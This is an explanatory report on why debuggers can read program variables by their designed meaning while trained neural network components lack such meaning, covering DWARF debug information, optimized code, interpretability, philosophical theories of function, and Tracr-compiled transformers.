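# Why neural network components lack the designed semantics that software debuggers rely on

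## How a debugger connects machine state to the programmer's meaning

A debugger lets a programmer halt a running program at a chosen point, read the values the program holds there, possibly change one, and then resume the program. GDB, the GNU project's debugger, is among the most widely used, and its manual documents operations that nearly all debuggers share.

Neural networks, the trained systems behind current language models, also run on ordinary computers as long sequences of arithmetic. Anyone with access to a network can halt it midway and read the numbers inside, but those numbers are far harder to use than the values in a conventional program. This is mostly because training does not give a network's parts designed semantics, the meanings that a programmer assigns to a program's parts before it runs and that the compiler preserves or records. How much this matters depends on what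 a debugger uses designed semantics for.

### From source code to addresses and registers

A programmer writes source code using names for functions, variables and types of data. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, each stored at a numbered address in memory. The processor executes the instructions one after another, keeping its place in a register called the program counter. Registers are a small set of storage slots inside the processor, and whatever does not fit in them stays in memory. An instruction that adds two numbers refers to registers or addresses, so it would run identically whatever the programmer had called the variables.

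The compiler connects the two levels by writing debug information alongside the program. Red Hat's *Possible issues with debugging and inspecting compiler optimized binaries* (2020) lists three parts of this information: the source line for each machine instruction, the locations of the variables, and the means of working back through the chain of function calls. Many compilers write it in the DWARF format, whose current standard is the DWARF Committee's *DWARF Debugging Information Format Version 5* (2017). The committee's *DWARF Debugging Information Format Version 6* (2026), still a working draft in April 2026, keeps the same three parts.

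The line table is in principle a grid with one row for every machine instruction and columns for the source file, the line, the position within the line, and whether the instruction begins a statement. The full table would be impractically large, so compilers drop rows that repeat the previous one and store the rest as a compact code, which the debugger expands when it needs the table. The debugger can then look up the line for a given address or the address for a given line.

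Each variable has its own entry, which gives its name, a reference to its type, and a description of its location. The type matters because the same four bytes can encode a whole number, a fraction, or four letters. The location may be a memory address, a register, or a short formula that the debugger evaluates, such as "24 bytes below the base of the current function's storage". If the variable's location changes during its lifetime, the compiler instead writes a location list, which pairs ranges of instruction addresses with the variable's location while the program counter is in each range.

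How complete these records are depends on the compiler. The DWARF Committee describes its standard as permissive. A compiler can record a variable's location in memory, omit the period when the variable is in a register, and still produce valid DWARF, but the debugger's user gets less accurate values for that period.

### Stopping the program and reading the stack

A breakpoint is a chosen point at which the debugger halts the program. When the programmer requests one at line 4, GDB looks up the line's address in the line table and overwrites the code there with a special instruction. The debugger takes control when the processor executes that instruction. According to GDB's *Setting Breakpoints*, the program halts just before the original instruction would have run, and GDB restores the original code as soon as the program stops. If a line corresponds to several addresses, for instance because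 the compiler has copied a short function into every place that calls it (inlining), GDB sets the breakpoint at all of them.

A conditional breakpoint includes a test, as in `break 4 if i == n`. GDB evaluates the test each time the program reaches the line, and stops the program only if the test is true. GDB can evaluate the test only where the names in it have a meaning. If a name has no meaning at one of the breakpoint's addresses, GDB disables the breakpoint there and prints a message such as `No symbol "a" in current context`.

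Watchpoints attach to data instead of code, and halt the program when a value changes. Programmers usually use them when a variable has the wrong value and they don't know which line set it. GDB's *Watchpoints*, a page on the debugger's internals, describes the hardware behind them on 32-bit x86 processors, which have four debug registers that can each watch up to four bytes of memory. For anything larger than 16 bytes, or for a value that depends on a register, GDB has to use a software watchpoint, running the program one instruction at a time and testing the value after each, which is very slow. Software watchpoints are also a little less precise, because they report a change at the next statement rather than at the exact instruction, as GDB's *Set Watchpoints* notes.

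Each function call gets its own block of memory, called a stack frame. According to the GDB manual, a frame holds the call's arguments, the function's local variables and the address at which the function is executing. The frame disappears when the function returns. A function that calls itself has several frames at once, all with the same variable names.

To read the frames below the current one, the debugger has to reconstruct the register values that went with them. The processor has only one set of registers, and each new function may overwrite them after saving the old contents in its own frame. The debug information includes a table of rules for recovering these values, with a row for each code address and a column for each register. A register's rule might be that it is unchanged since the call, or that its old contents are stored at a certain distance from the frame's address. The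 debugger uses the rules to work out the caller's register values, then those of the caller's caller, and so on to the start of the program. The DWARF Committee calls this virtual unwinding because it leaves the halted program unchanged.

An example in GDB's *Program Variables* shows what unwinding makes possible. Two functions, `foo` and `bar`, call each other, and each has an argument called `a`. With the program halted in the innermost call to `foo`, printing `a` gives 10. In an earlier call to `foo`, two frames up, the same command gives 5. Both answers are correct because what a name refers to depends on the frame.

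### A loop that runs once too often

Here is a C function that takes an array `a` of `n` numbers and averages them.

```
1  double average(const int *a, int n) {
2      int sum = 0;
3      for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
4          sum += a[i];
5      return (double)sum / n;
6  }
```

C numbers the positions in an array from zero, so an array of three has positions 0, 1 and 2. The loop should continue while `i` is less than `n`, but it continues while `i` is less than or equal to `n`, so it runs one extra time and reads whatever is in memory after the array. If the array holds 4, 8 and 6, and the next four bytes in memory hold 90, the function returns 36 instead of 6. C leaves the outcome of such a read undefined, so this example assumes a plain build without optimization.

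A programmer who suspects the end of the loop sets the conditional breakpoint `break 4 if i == n`, and the program halts. Printing the variables shows that `i` and `n` are both 3 and that `a[i]` is 90, a number nobody put in the array. One frame up, in the function that called `average`, the array has three elements, so the caller passed the right length and the fault must lie in the loop. To check this, the programmer runs the program to line 5, where `sum` is 108, changes `sum` to 18 and resumes. The function now returns 6, so the rest of it works, and the fix is to delete the equals sign in the loop condition.

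The key step in this session is reading `i`, whose value is 3. That is a valid integer, correctly stored, and it causes no processor error. In a loop that printed "page 1 of 3" through "page 3 of 3", `i` could correctly hold 3 at the same point. Here it is wrong because `i` is meant to select elements of the array, and the array has no element 3. The debug information records the variable's name, its type (`int`), its location and the stretch of code in which the name applies, but not its purpose. The programmer knows that purpose from writing or reading the loop.

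### Five guarantees

The session relied on five things, and it would have stalled if any of them had been missing.

1. Each name has one meaning at a time: in the halted call, at line 4, `i` refers to the position in the array and to nothing else.
2. Each variable has separate storage, so that setting `sum` to 18 leaves `i`, `n` and the array as they were.
3. Each variable has a known location, which the debugger can look up for the point where the program has halted.
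4. Each operation has a known place in the order of execution, so that "just before line 4 runs with `i` equal to `n`" picks out a definite moment.
5. Each variable has an intended value, which someone can state and compare with the value actually there.

Names, storage, locations and order come from the programming language and the compiler. Intended values come from people, who keep them in comments, tests, documentation and their own memory. Work on the quality of debug information tends to respect this division. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, describe what complete and correct debug information would let a user do: stop at every point the source program reaches, examine every variable there that is in scope and has a well-defined value, and see values consistent with the meaning of the source code. A debugger that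 met all three conditions would display `i = 3` faithfully but would have no grounds for calling it a mistake.

### How ordinary software bends the guarantees

In practice, programmers get something weaker than a guarantee, because most released software has gone through an optimizing compiler. Such a compiler treats the source code as "just a specification for computations", in Red Hat's phrase, and may delete, merge and reorder operations as long as the visible results stay the same.

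The best-known problem is a variable that has no location. If the programmer defines a variable and never uses it, the compiler removes it and the debugger cannot show it, as GDB's *Optimized Code* warns. DWARF has an empty location description for things that exist in the source but not in the machine code. In such cases the user often sees the message `<optimized out>`. Red Hat's *Variable Tracking at Assignments* describes a change to the GCC compiler that makes the message rarer by annotating the code so that each optimization step keeps track of the variables. The message can mislead. Stinnett and Kell point out that it often appears while the program still represents the variable in some form, in which case the compiler has lost only the variable's description.

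Stinnett and Kell illustrate the point with a location list for a single variable over four consecutive ranges of addresses. In the first range, the variable is in the register RDX. In the second, it has no storage, but the debugger can compute its value by subtracting one register from another and dividing by four. In the third, it is back in RDX, and in the fourth, it is in memory, on the stack. The loop index `i` in `average` could easily lose its storage in the same way. A compiler can discard `i` and keep only a pointer that advances through the array, four bytes per element. The value of `i` is then the pointer's distance in bytes from the start of the array, divided by four.

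This kind of recovery has a limit. In another of their examples, a program sets `x` to 1 and then `b` to `x + 2`. After the compiler reuses `x`'s storage, a debugger can still compute `x` as `b - 2`. Once `b` is gone too, no formula over the program's current state can recover `x`, and present tools have no way to save it beforehand.

Variables can also share storage. Registers are scarce, so a compiler reuses a variable's register for another variable once the program has finished with the first. Over a whole run, RDX would therefore take on a series of unrelated meanings. The debugger can still tell which variable the register holds, because that depends only on the program counter, and the compiler's location lists record the addresses at which it changes. Where a variable's list has a gap, the debugger treats the variable as unavailable.

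Pointers raise a different difficulty because they deliberately let two names refer to the same storage, which programmers call aliasing. In a short C program on the reference page *GDB Watchpoint*, `p` points to the variable `a`, and the user has set a watchpoint on `*p`, meaning whatever `p` points to. The watchpoint fires when the program executes `a = 100`, although that line does not contain `p`. It fires again when the program makes `p` point to another variable, `b`, although that line changes neither `a` nor `b`. Aliasing causes bugs, but a programmer can detect it by comparing addresses and can find where it began in the source code.

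When a compiler reorders statements, it can also break the rule that each name has one meaning. In Red Hat's example, the source lines are `a = b + c`, `d = e * f` and `g = d + a`, in that order. The compiler may compute `d` first, to give the multiplication time to finish. A user who halts the program straight after the second line then finds a new value in `d` and an old one in `a`, a combination that never occurs in the program as written. A compiler may also unroll a loop and work on four passes at once, so that one local variable has four current values. Inlining can put several different variables called `i` at the same point in the code.

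A stripped binary is an executable file from which someone has removed the symbols and debug information, commonly to save space or to hinder inspection. Security analysts run such a file through a decompiler, a tool that translates machine code into something like source code. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a small function that splits a number into two factors. The original function was named `createDimensions` and took an array `arr` and a number `size`. The decompiler Ghidra produced correct code, but it named the function `FUN_00101140`, the arguments `param_1` and `param_2`, and the variables `iVar1` and `iVar2`.

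Every operation is there, and a patient reader can work out what the function computes. Language models can now guess names. LLM4Decompile, an earlier model of this kind, turned the same function into readable code that omitted the condition for ending the loop, so it behaved differently. Decaf has a model propose many versions, recompiles them, and uses a second model to choose the one that best matches the original machine code. It produced functionally correct code for 83.9% of functions in a benchmark of stripped, optimized programs, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier model. Its first choice for the factoring function was also functionally correct, but it named the function `get_shape` and made the two factors the columns and rows of an image, although the original contains no reference to an image. The machine code determines what the function does but is equally consistent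 with several purposes.

These failures are serious for the people who encounter them, and they show that values in software don't always come with clear labels. But the missing meaning did exist, because a programmer named the variable `size` and intended the loop to stop. A developer with the source code can often recover most of the labels by rebuilding without optimization, though Stinnett and Kell note that some programs, including the Linux kernel, cannot be built that way.

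### A transformer in outline

This report compares conventional software with the transformer, the design behind most language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the transformer's parts compactly, and the outline here follows those definitions.

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector at each token's position is the start of the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The network then passes the stream through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward block), and each block computes a vector for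 every position and adds it in. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r⁽⁰⁾ is the list of starting vectors.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then brings in a mixture of information from them in those proportions. For example, the word "it" can pick up information from the noun it stands for.

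The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix (a table of numbers) to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to bring it back to the length of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector after the nonlinear function. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Arora and colleagues used for their main experiments, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

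A network's weights are the entries of its matrices, and they stay the same from one input to the next once training is over. Activations are the numbers that the network computes on a particular input, such as the value of a neuron or the contents of the residual stream at the fifth token. Someone who halts a network to look inside usually reads the activations.

Nobody chooses the weights one by one. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network has done. For a language model this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Gradient descent then computes, for every weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

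w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Repeated over an enormous quantity of text, these small corrections produce a network that predicts well.

To predict the next word well, a network has to keep track of properties of its input. In one test, Arora and colleagues give the network the words "The athlete that the managers like" and check whether it prefers "does" or "do" as the next word. The right choice depends on "athlete", which is singular, and not on "managers", which is plural and closer. A network that reliably gets such sentences right must represent somewhere in its activations that the main subject is singular, and must use this when it scores the next word. A property of the input that a network represents and uses in this way is called a feature. Researchers dispute the exact definition, and Arora and colleagues apply the word to whatever units they trace a computation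 over. A programmer writing a grammar checker would have declared a named variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, but in a trained network researchers have to run experiments to find which activations carry that information.

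## Designed meaning, and what training puts in its place

If researchers use such experiments to find a neuron whose value is high whenever the main subject of a sentence is singular, they may say that the neuron means "singular subject". A programmer similarly says that `i` means the position in an array. The two statements rest on different facts, because people use "meaning" for at least three properties of a component.

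### Designed, functional and attributed meaning

A component's designed meaning is the one somebody assigned to it beforehand. Its functional meaning is what it does for the rest of the system. Its attributed meaning is a label an observer gives it. In well-written software the three usually agree, so programmers rarely need to tell them apart.

A variable's designed meaning can differ from its name and from what the code does with it. For example, a shop's program might once have added up the prices in an order and stored the sum in `total`. A later programmer changed the loop to keep the highest price instead, but didn't rename the variable. If the change was deliberate, `total` is now designed to hold the highest price, and the rest of the program uses it that way, perhaps to decide whether a parcel needs insurance. A newcomer who sees `total = 90` in a debugger will mistake it for the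 sum. If the programmer made the change by accident while tidying the loop, `total` is still meant to hold the sum, and the program has a bug. The code is identical in both cases and `total` does the same job, so the code alone can't show which meaning the programmer intended.

A stripped binary no longer contains its designed meanings, but it keeps its functional meanings because the instructions are intact. Any name that an analyst or a language model supplies is an attributed meaning, such as the `get_shape` that a model gave to `createDimensions`.

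A heart valve has a function, which is to keep blood from flowing backwards, although it never had a designed meaning. It also makes a sound when it closes, which doctors use as a sign of the valve's condition even though the sound does nothing for the circulation. *Function and Teleology* makes the same distinction for the whole heart, explaining that natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood and that the beating sound was a by-product. Windshield wipers also have a function, but they are on the car because a manufacturer put them there to clear water.

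A trained neuron is closer to the valve than to the wipers or the variable, because nobody assigned it a meaning. It affects later layers, and those effects may amount to a function. A researcher may also have labeled it after looking at the inputs that give it a high value. The label can be wrong, as "sum" was for `total`, and there is no programmer to ask. It can also describe those inputs correctly without describing what the neuron does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. A neuron might likewise have a high value for singular subjects without anything in the later layers depending on it.

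### Olah's comparison with reverse engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks. Chris Olah, one of its leading researchers, wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which compares it with the reverse engineering of software as follows.

| Conventional program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
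| Program binary | Parameters (the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction among the activations |

A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the values of a layer's neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron's value plus 0.8 times another's. Olah includes directions because a network does not have to represent each feature with its own neuron.

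The table has no row for source code or debug information. Olah compares neural networks to a binary as a reverse engineer receives it, generally without variable names. Memory is one long run of bytes, so the reverse engineer must segment it into variables before working out what each one represents. Eight bytes might hold a single large number, or the width and height of an image. Someone who mistakes the width and height for one number will try to interpret a quantity that the program never uses.

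Segmentation makes a large state manageable. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint states, but a reader who can understand each variable separately needs only thirty short descriptions. Olah argues that activations, which are also long lists of numbers, need to be segmented in the same way. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so it makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what the two activations stand for, just as `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are.

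Hardware makes segmentation easier in conventional software. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together within a byte. Olah suggests that the nonlinear function in an MLP block similarly encourages features to line up with single neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. The function does not determine which feature goes with which neuron, and Olah reports that many neurons don't line up with a single feature.

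Olah also holds that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program's operations use it. This is true of functional meaning. A reverse engineer who traced `total` through the shop's program would find that it holds the highest price, despite its name. But if the change was a mistake, tracing would still give that answer and miss the designed meaning.

The comparison between trained networks and software binaries is weakest on where each comes from. An analyst can sometimes check a guess about a binary against its original source code, but an ordinary trained network has no source code of this kind. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Early networks were often an exception, because people set their weights by hand and could see how the weights produced the behaviour, as *NeuroAI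 for AI Safety* (2024) notes.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that source-level debugging has no counterpart in a trained network can be put in three steps.

1. Source-level debugging needs a map from machine state to meaning that somebody fixed before the inspection.
2. Training computes its loss from the network's outputs alone.
3. So nothing assigns a meaning to an inner unit, and a debugger has no map to use.

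Security analysts seem to be a counterexample to the opening premise, because they run debuggers on stripped binaries using names they have just made up. A map can therefore be made during the inspection, as long as it exists by the time someone uses it to read a value.

An earlier map has the advantage of being independent of the program's behaviour. An analyst who has only the machine code of `average`, the function whose loop ran once too often, could accurately conclude that it adds up `n + 1` elements and divides by `n`. To call the last pass a mistake, the analyst has to know what an average is, and that knowledge is not in the code. A map used to recognise wrong values, and not only to read values, therefore has to draw on more than the behaviour under inspection.

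The premise about the loss holds for standard training. On one example, the loss is L = ℓ(f(x; w), y), where x is the input, w the weights, f(x; w) the network's output, and y the correct answer. An inner activation h affects the output, but nothing in the formula compares h itself with anything. Gradient descent does reach inside the network. For a weight w that feeds directly into a neuron h at one position, the chain rule gives

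∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂h · ∂h/∂w.

The factor ∂L/∂h is the rate at which the loss changes as h increases. If it is negative, training adjusts the weight to raise h on that input. This gives a direction for h but no target value, and the direction can reverse later as other weights change. Two networks with the same outputs get the same loss, however much they differ inside, and because of symmetries in the weights, every network has many such equivalents.

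The blogger and computer scientist kripken (2026) points out that a network learning chess gets examples of good output, but no instructions on whether to memorise positions or calculate moves, or how many moves ahead to look.

Most chatbots are further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that people have rated highly. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this changes what training selects for. Training on next words stabilises a tendency to continue text in statistically probable ways, whereas RLHF rejects inappropriate answers because of what they mean. Meaning therefore affects the score, but only at the level of whole answers, because the raters never see individual neurons.

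Designers can also add terms to the loss that do apply to inner units. The most direct kind compares a chosen unit with a label:

L′ = L + λ(h − c)²,

where c might be 1 if the subject is singular and 0 if it is plural, and λ sets how much the match counts. Researchers have built networks on this principle, called concept bottleneck models. Here somebody really has assigned h a meaning before training, and a debugger could display the unit by name. The price is that people must list the properties in advance and label examples of each, and even then the added term rewards a match only on those examples.

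Other added terms are less specific. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists think about representation, discusses methods that encourage "disentanglement". Definitions vary, but roughly, separate parts of the representation should track separate properties. A loss of this kind constrains how a network arranges its information, but training can still determine which part tracks which property. Baker and colleagues also cite a finding that greater disentanglement does not necessarily help a network handle new combinations of familiar properties. They take this as a sign that having a convenient format inside a network is a separate matter from what the network does with it.

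Architecture can also constrain inner units. Equivariant networks, which scientists use for physical systems such as molecules, acquire inner representations consistent with physical geometry, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In the simplest case, if the input x rotates by R, a group of three inner numbers rotates with it, so that h(Rx) = R h(x). The designers know in advance that those three numbers form a vector in space, but training determines whether it represents a force or the direction of a chemical bond, so they have the equivalent of a variable's type without its name.

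Even an ordinary transformer has some designed meaning. The vocabulary fixes which token each starting vector and each final score represents, and an attention weight is always the share that one position takes from another. Designers could fix the meaning of more components by supplying labels, but standard training assigns no meaning to a neuron or to a direction in the residual stream.

### What people did design

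In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to the idea that nobody knows how these systems work. They argue that people know the mechanistic structure of neural networks "because we designed and built them", and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They consider saying otherwise a form of mysterianism, the doctrine that humans cannot understand the mind, wrongly applied to a known mechanism. In a passage that kripken quotes, they ask why someone who understands a single unit should fail to understand thousands of them.

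Everything on their list is true, and ordinary debuggers work on the code that runs a transformer. That code is a conventional program whose programmers chose the layers, the array shapes and the attention rule. In a language model, attention at each position must ignore later tokens, so the code sets the attention weights for later positions to zero. If that line is missing, the word the network is supposed to predict leaks into its input during training, and the loss is misleadingly low. A programmer who halts the program after the attention step and prints the weights will find positive numbers where the design requires zeros. All five guarantees hold for that array, including the guarantee that it has an intended value.

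The same debugger can print the residual stream at the fifth token, with its name, location and shape. It cannot show what the 2,017th number in that vector stands for, because no line of the program refers to that number in particular. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, grants that researchers can completely describe, at a low level, the function a network computes, but argues that this description tells them very little about how the network handles higher-level properties, such as whether a subject is singular.

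In reply to Guest and colleagues, kripken uses three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the task a system performs, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. With neural networks, people know the top and bottom levels but largely not the middle one. The middle level matters in practice even for conventional software. Someone may know that a program plays chess and have the machine it runs on, but not know that it looks only three moves ahead and will miss a threat that takes four.

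A single unit, kripken points out, is roughly equivalent to logistic regression, a simple statistical model that cannot identify legal chess moves. Large networks, however, can play chess at close to the level of the best humans. One unit's arithmetic is not enough to determine which of a vast number of possible procedures the whole network follows.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Guest and colleagues accept that people do not understand "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model", which is close to saying that nobody designed the learned content. For kripken, compression itself requires a method, so there is still an unknown algorithm. The two sides disagree partly over vocabulary. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research, two technical and two cultural. The stricter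 technical use requires a claim about causes, and the looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Guest and colleagues apply the word to the known structure that engineers built, so "we know the mechanism" can be true in their sense while the algorithm remains unknown.

Their objection is still a useful corrective. When a network's weights are available, people can inspect every weight and activation, so "black box" describes it poorly. The training objectives are also fully explicit, as the blogger segyges stresses, since nobody could run the training otherwise. A system's unpredictability does not prove that people fail to understand it, or that it has a mind. The specific thing designers lack is a record of what the learned parts stand for.

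### Functions without a designer

Another objection is that the lack of assigned meanings doesn't matter. Hearts had a function before anyone studied them, and training may give neurons functions in a similar way.

Many philosophers hold that selection confers function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces the first developed version of this view to Larry Wright, who proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function and thumping is a side effect. A heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. The main rival account, from Robert Cummins, defines a part's function as its contribution to the system, whatever the part's history. Critics say this account cannot satisfactorily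 explain malfunction.

Teleosemantics extends the idea from organs to representations. Fred Dretske holds that an inner state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning as well as evolution. Ruth Millikan emphasizes the "consumers" of a representation more, meaning the parts of the system that act on it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her view with monkeys' calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that respond to them behave.

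Gradient descent fits this pattern fairly well. A neuron's incoming weights have their present values because earlier adjustments lowered the loss, so whatever the neuron did to lower it can reasonably be called its function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites in support the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory does not require biological evolution. Harding, who also draws on Shea, notes that the relevant task is easier to state for a network than for an animal, because training has an explicit objective.

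If this is right, training supplies something that resembles an intended value. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. That representation would be an error given what it is for, even though no programmer declared a variable for parts of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation, but its conditions are otherwise close to Harding's.

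Such functions may exist, but nobody wrote them down for a debugger to use. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, another Stanford Encyclopedia entry, describes how Galen explained organs by their service to the whole body in the second century. Physicians still did not have a correct account of the heart until William Harvey's work in the seventeenth century.

An inspector also cannot read such a function off the network's state. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, formed by accident. An accidental copy of a trained network would likewise have the same weights and activations as the original. On a strict selection theory, only the original's neurons would have functions, even though every measurement of the two networks would give the same result.

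Researchers therefore have to infer functions from experiments, and Harding sets out what the experiments must show. The first requirement is that the activations h carry information about a property Z. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h. If the probe does well on new inputs, the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

must be substantial. Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. The network must also use this information. To test that, the researcher alters h so that probes can no longer recover Z as well, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that some decodable information has no effect on behaviour, so a successful probe cannot settle the matter by itself.

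It is difficult to remove one piece of information from a network and leave everything else as it was. Harding's example is a model choosing between "waves" and "wave" to complete "The man with the children … at us". The same activations may carry both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence, and removing one could damage the other. Millikan's advice to look at the consumers is also hard to apply, because the consumers in a network are later units whose meanings are just as undocumented, whereas the code that reads a variable in a conventional program has names of its own.

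Even a complete history of selection may not single out one meaning. Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it along the Earth's magnetic field, down into the oxygen-free sediment where it thrives. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. In that case the magnets have misrepresented the way down if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate magnetic north. The two went together while selection was acting, so the history fits both descriptions. The same could be true of a neuron if two properties of a sentence always coincided in its training text. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that theories based on use often leave this kind of indeterminacy, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information for that reason.

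Functions can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of penguin flippers, which no longer have the function of flight, though they descend from forelimbs that evolution selected for it. Language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, as Harding observes, so a unit that formed in one stage may persist in the next because it does something else. Under these theories, the loss sets the standard for whatever function a unit has. If people often misspell a word in the training text, a unit that helps the network predict the misspelling is doing what training selected it for, whether or not the developers want it in the output.

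## Networks written by design, and what they show about trained ones

A trained neuron has no assigned meaning, but training may not be the only reason. Neurons might be unsuited to carrying assigned meanings the way variables do. Researchers can check this by studying networks with hand-written weights, because these use the same arithmetic as trained ones.

### A program compiled into a transformer

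*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a small language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. Operations that treat each position separately correspond to MLP blocks. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` to choose which positions to look at and `aggregate` to average the values there. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head.

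Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x".

```
1  is_x = (tokens == "x")
2  prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
3  frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Line 1 sets `is_x` to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. For each position, line 2 selects that position and all earlier ones, and line 3 averages `is_x` over them.

Tracr first works out which operations depend on which, and what values each variable can take. It builds an MLP block or an attention head for each operation and assigns these to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. It then lays out the residual stream, giving each variable its own dimensions, at right angles to those of all the others, which it keeps through every layer. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. For this program, the residual stream is 14 numbers wide. Twelve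 of them hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

Someone can now debug the network much as they would a C program. The first two rows below show what they would read on the input "x a c x" if they halted the network after the first MLP block and then after the second attention block. For the third row, they set `is_x` to 1 at the letter "a" before resuming.

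| Value | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| `frac_prevs` after the change | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

All five guarantees hold. The change to `is_x` alters only what the program computes from it, and the RASP source gives the intended values. If the last entry of the second row were 2/3, a reader could tell something was wrong, because two of the four letters are "x".

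A variable does not need a coordinate to itself. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of the residual stream could make each coordinate a mix of several variables. The network would compute the same results, and anyone with a record of the rotation could undo it.

### What training does to the labels

Tracr's layout is wasteful, because it reserves space for a variable even in layers that never use it. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and froze every other weight. Their loss rewarded the compressed network for matching the original's output and also the original's values at each layer:

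L = L_out + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled network and ĥᵢ the output of the same layer in the compressed one.

The network that counts the letter "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input for "x" each mostly had their own dimension. The inputs for the other letters, which are irrelevant to the task, had disappeared. The inputs for position shared dimensions, and their directions were no longer at right angles, which is a small case of superposition.

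A second program, which sorts numbers, changed more under compression. The compiled version represents each number's destination as a row of zeros with a single 1. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. The discrepancy came from the destination variable, which the compressed network seems to have stored as a single number. A reader relying on the compiler's labels would misread that variable. Optimized software has a similar problem when a compiler moves a variable without updating its location list.

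This is close to a controlled experiment, because the task, the architecture and nearly all the weights stayed the same. Training one matrix was enough to make a label wrong, even with a loss that penalised departures from the original values. But the experiment covers only two short programs and one compression method. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers include. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

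### A Breakout network written in one reply

Until recently, people had compiled programs into weights only by hand or with tools such as Tracr. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write small game-playing networks from scratch. One plays a simplified version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra produced all the weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape trained for 500 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method.

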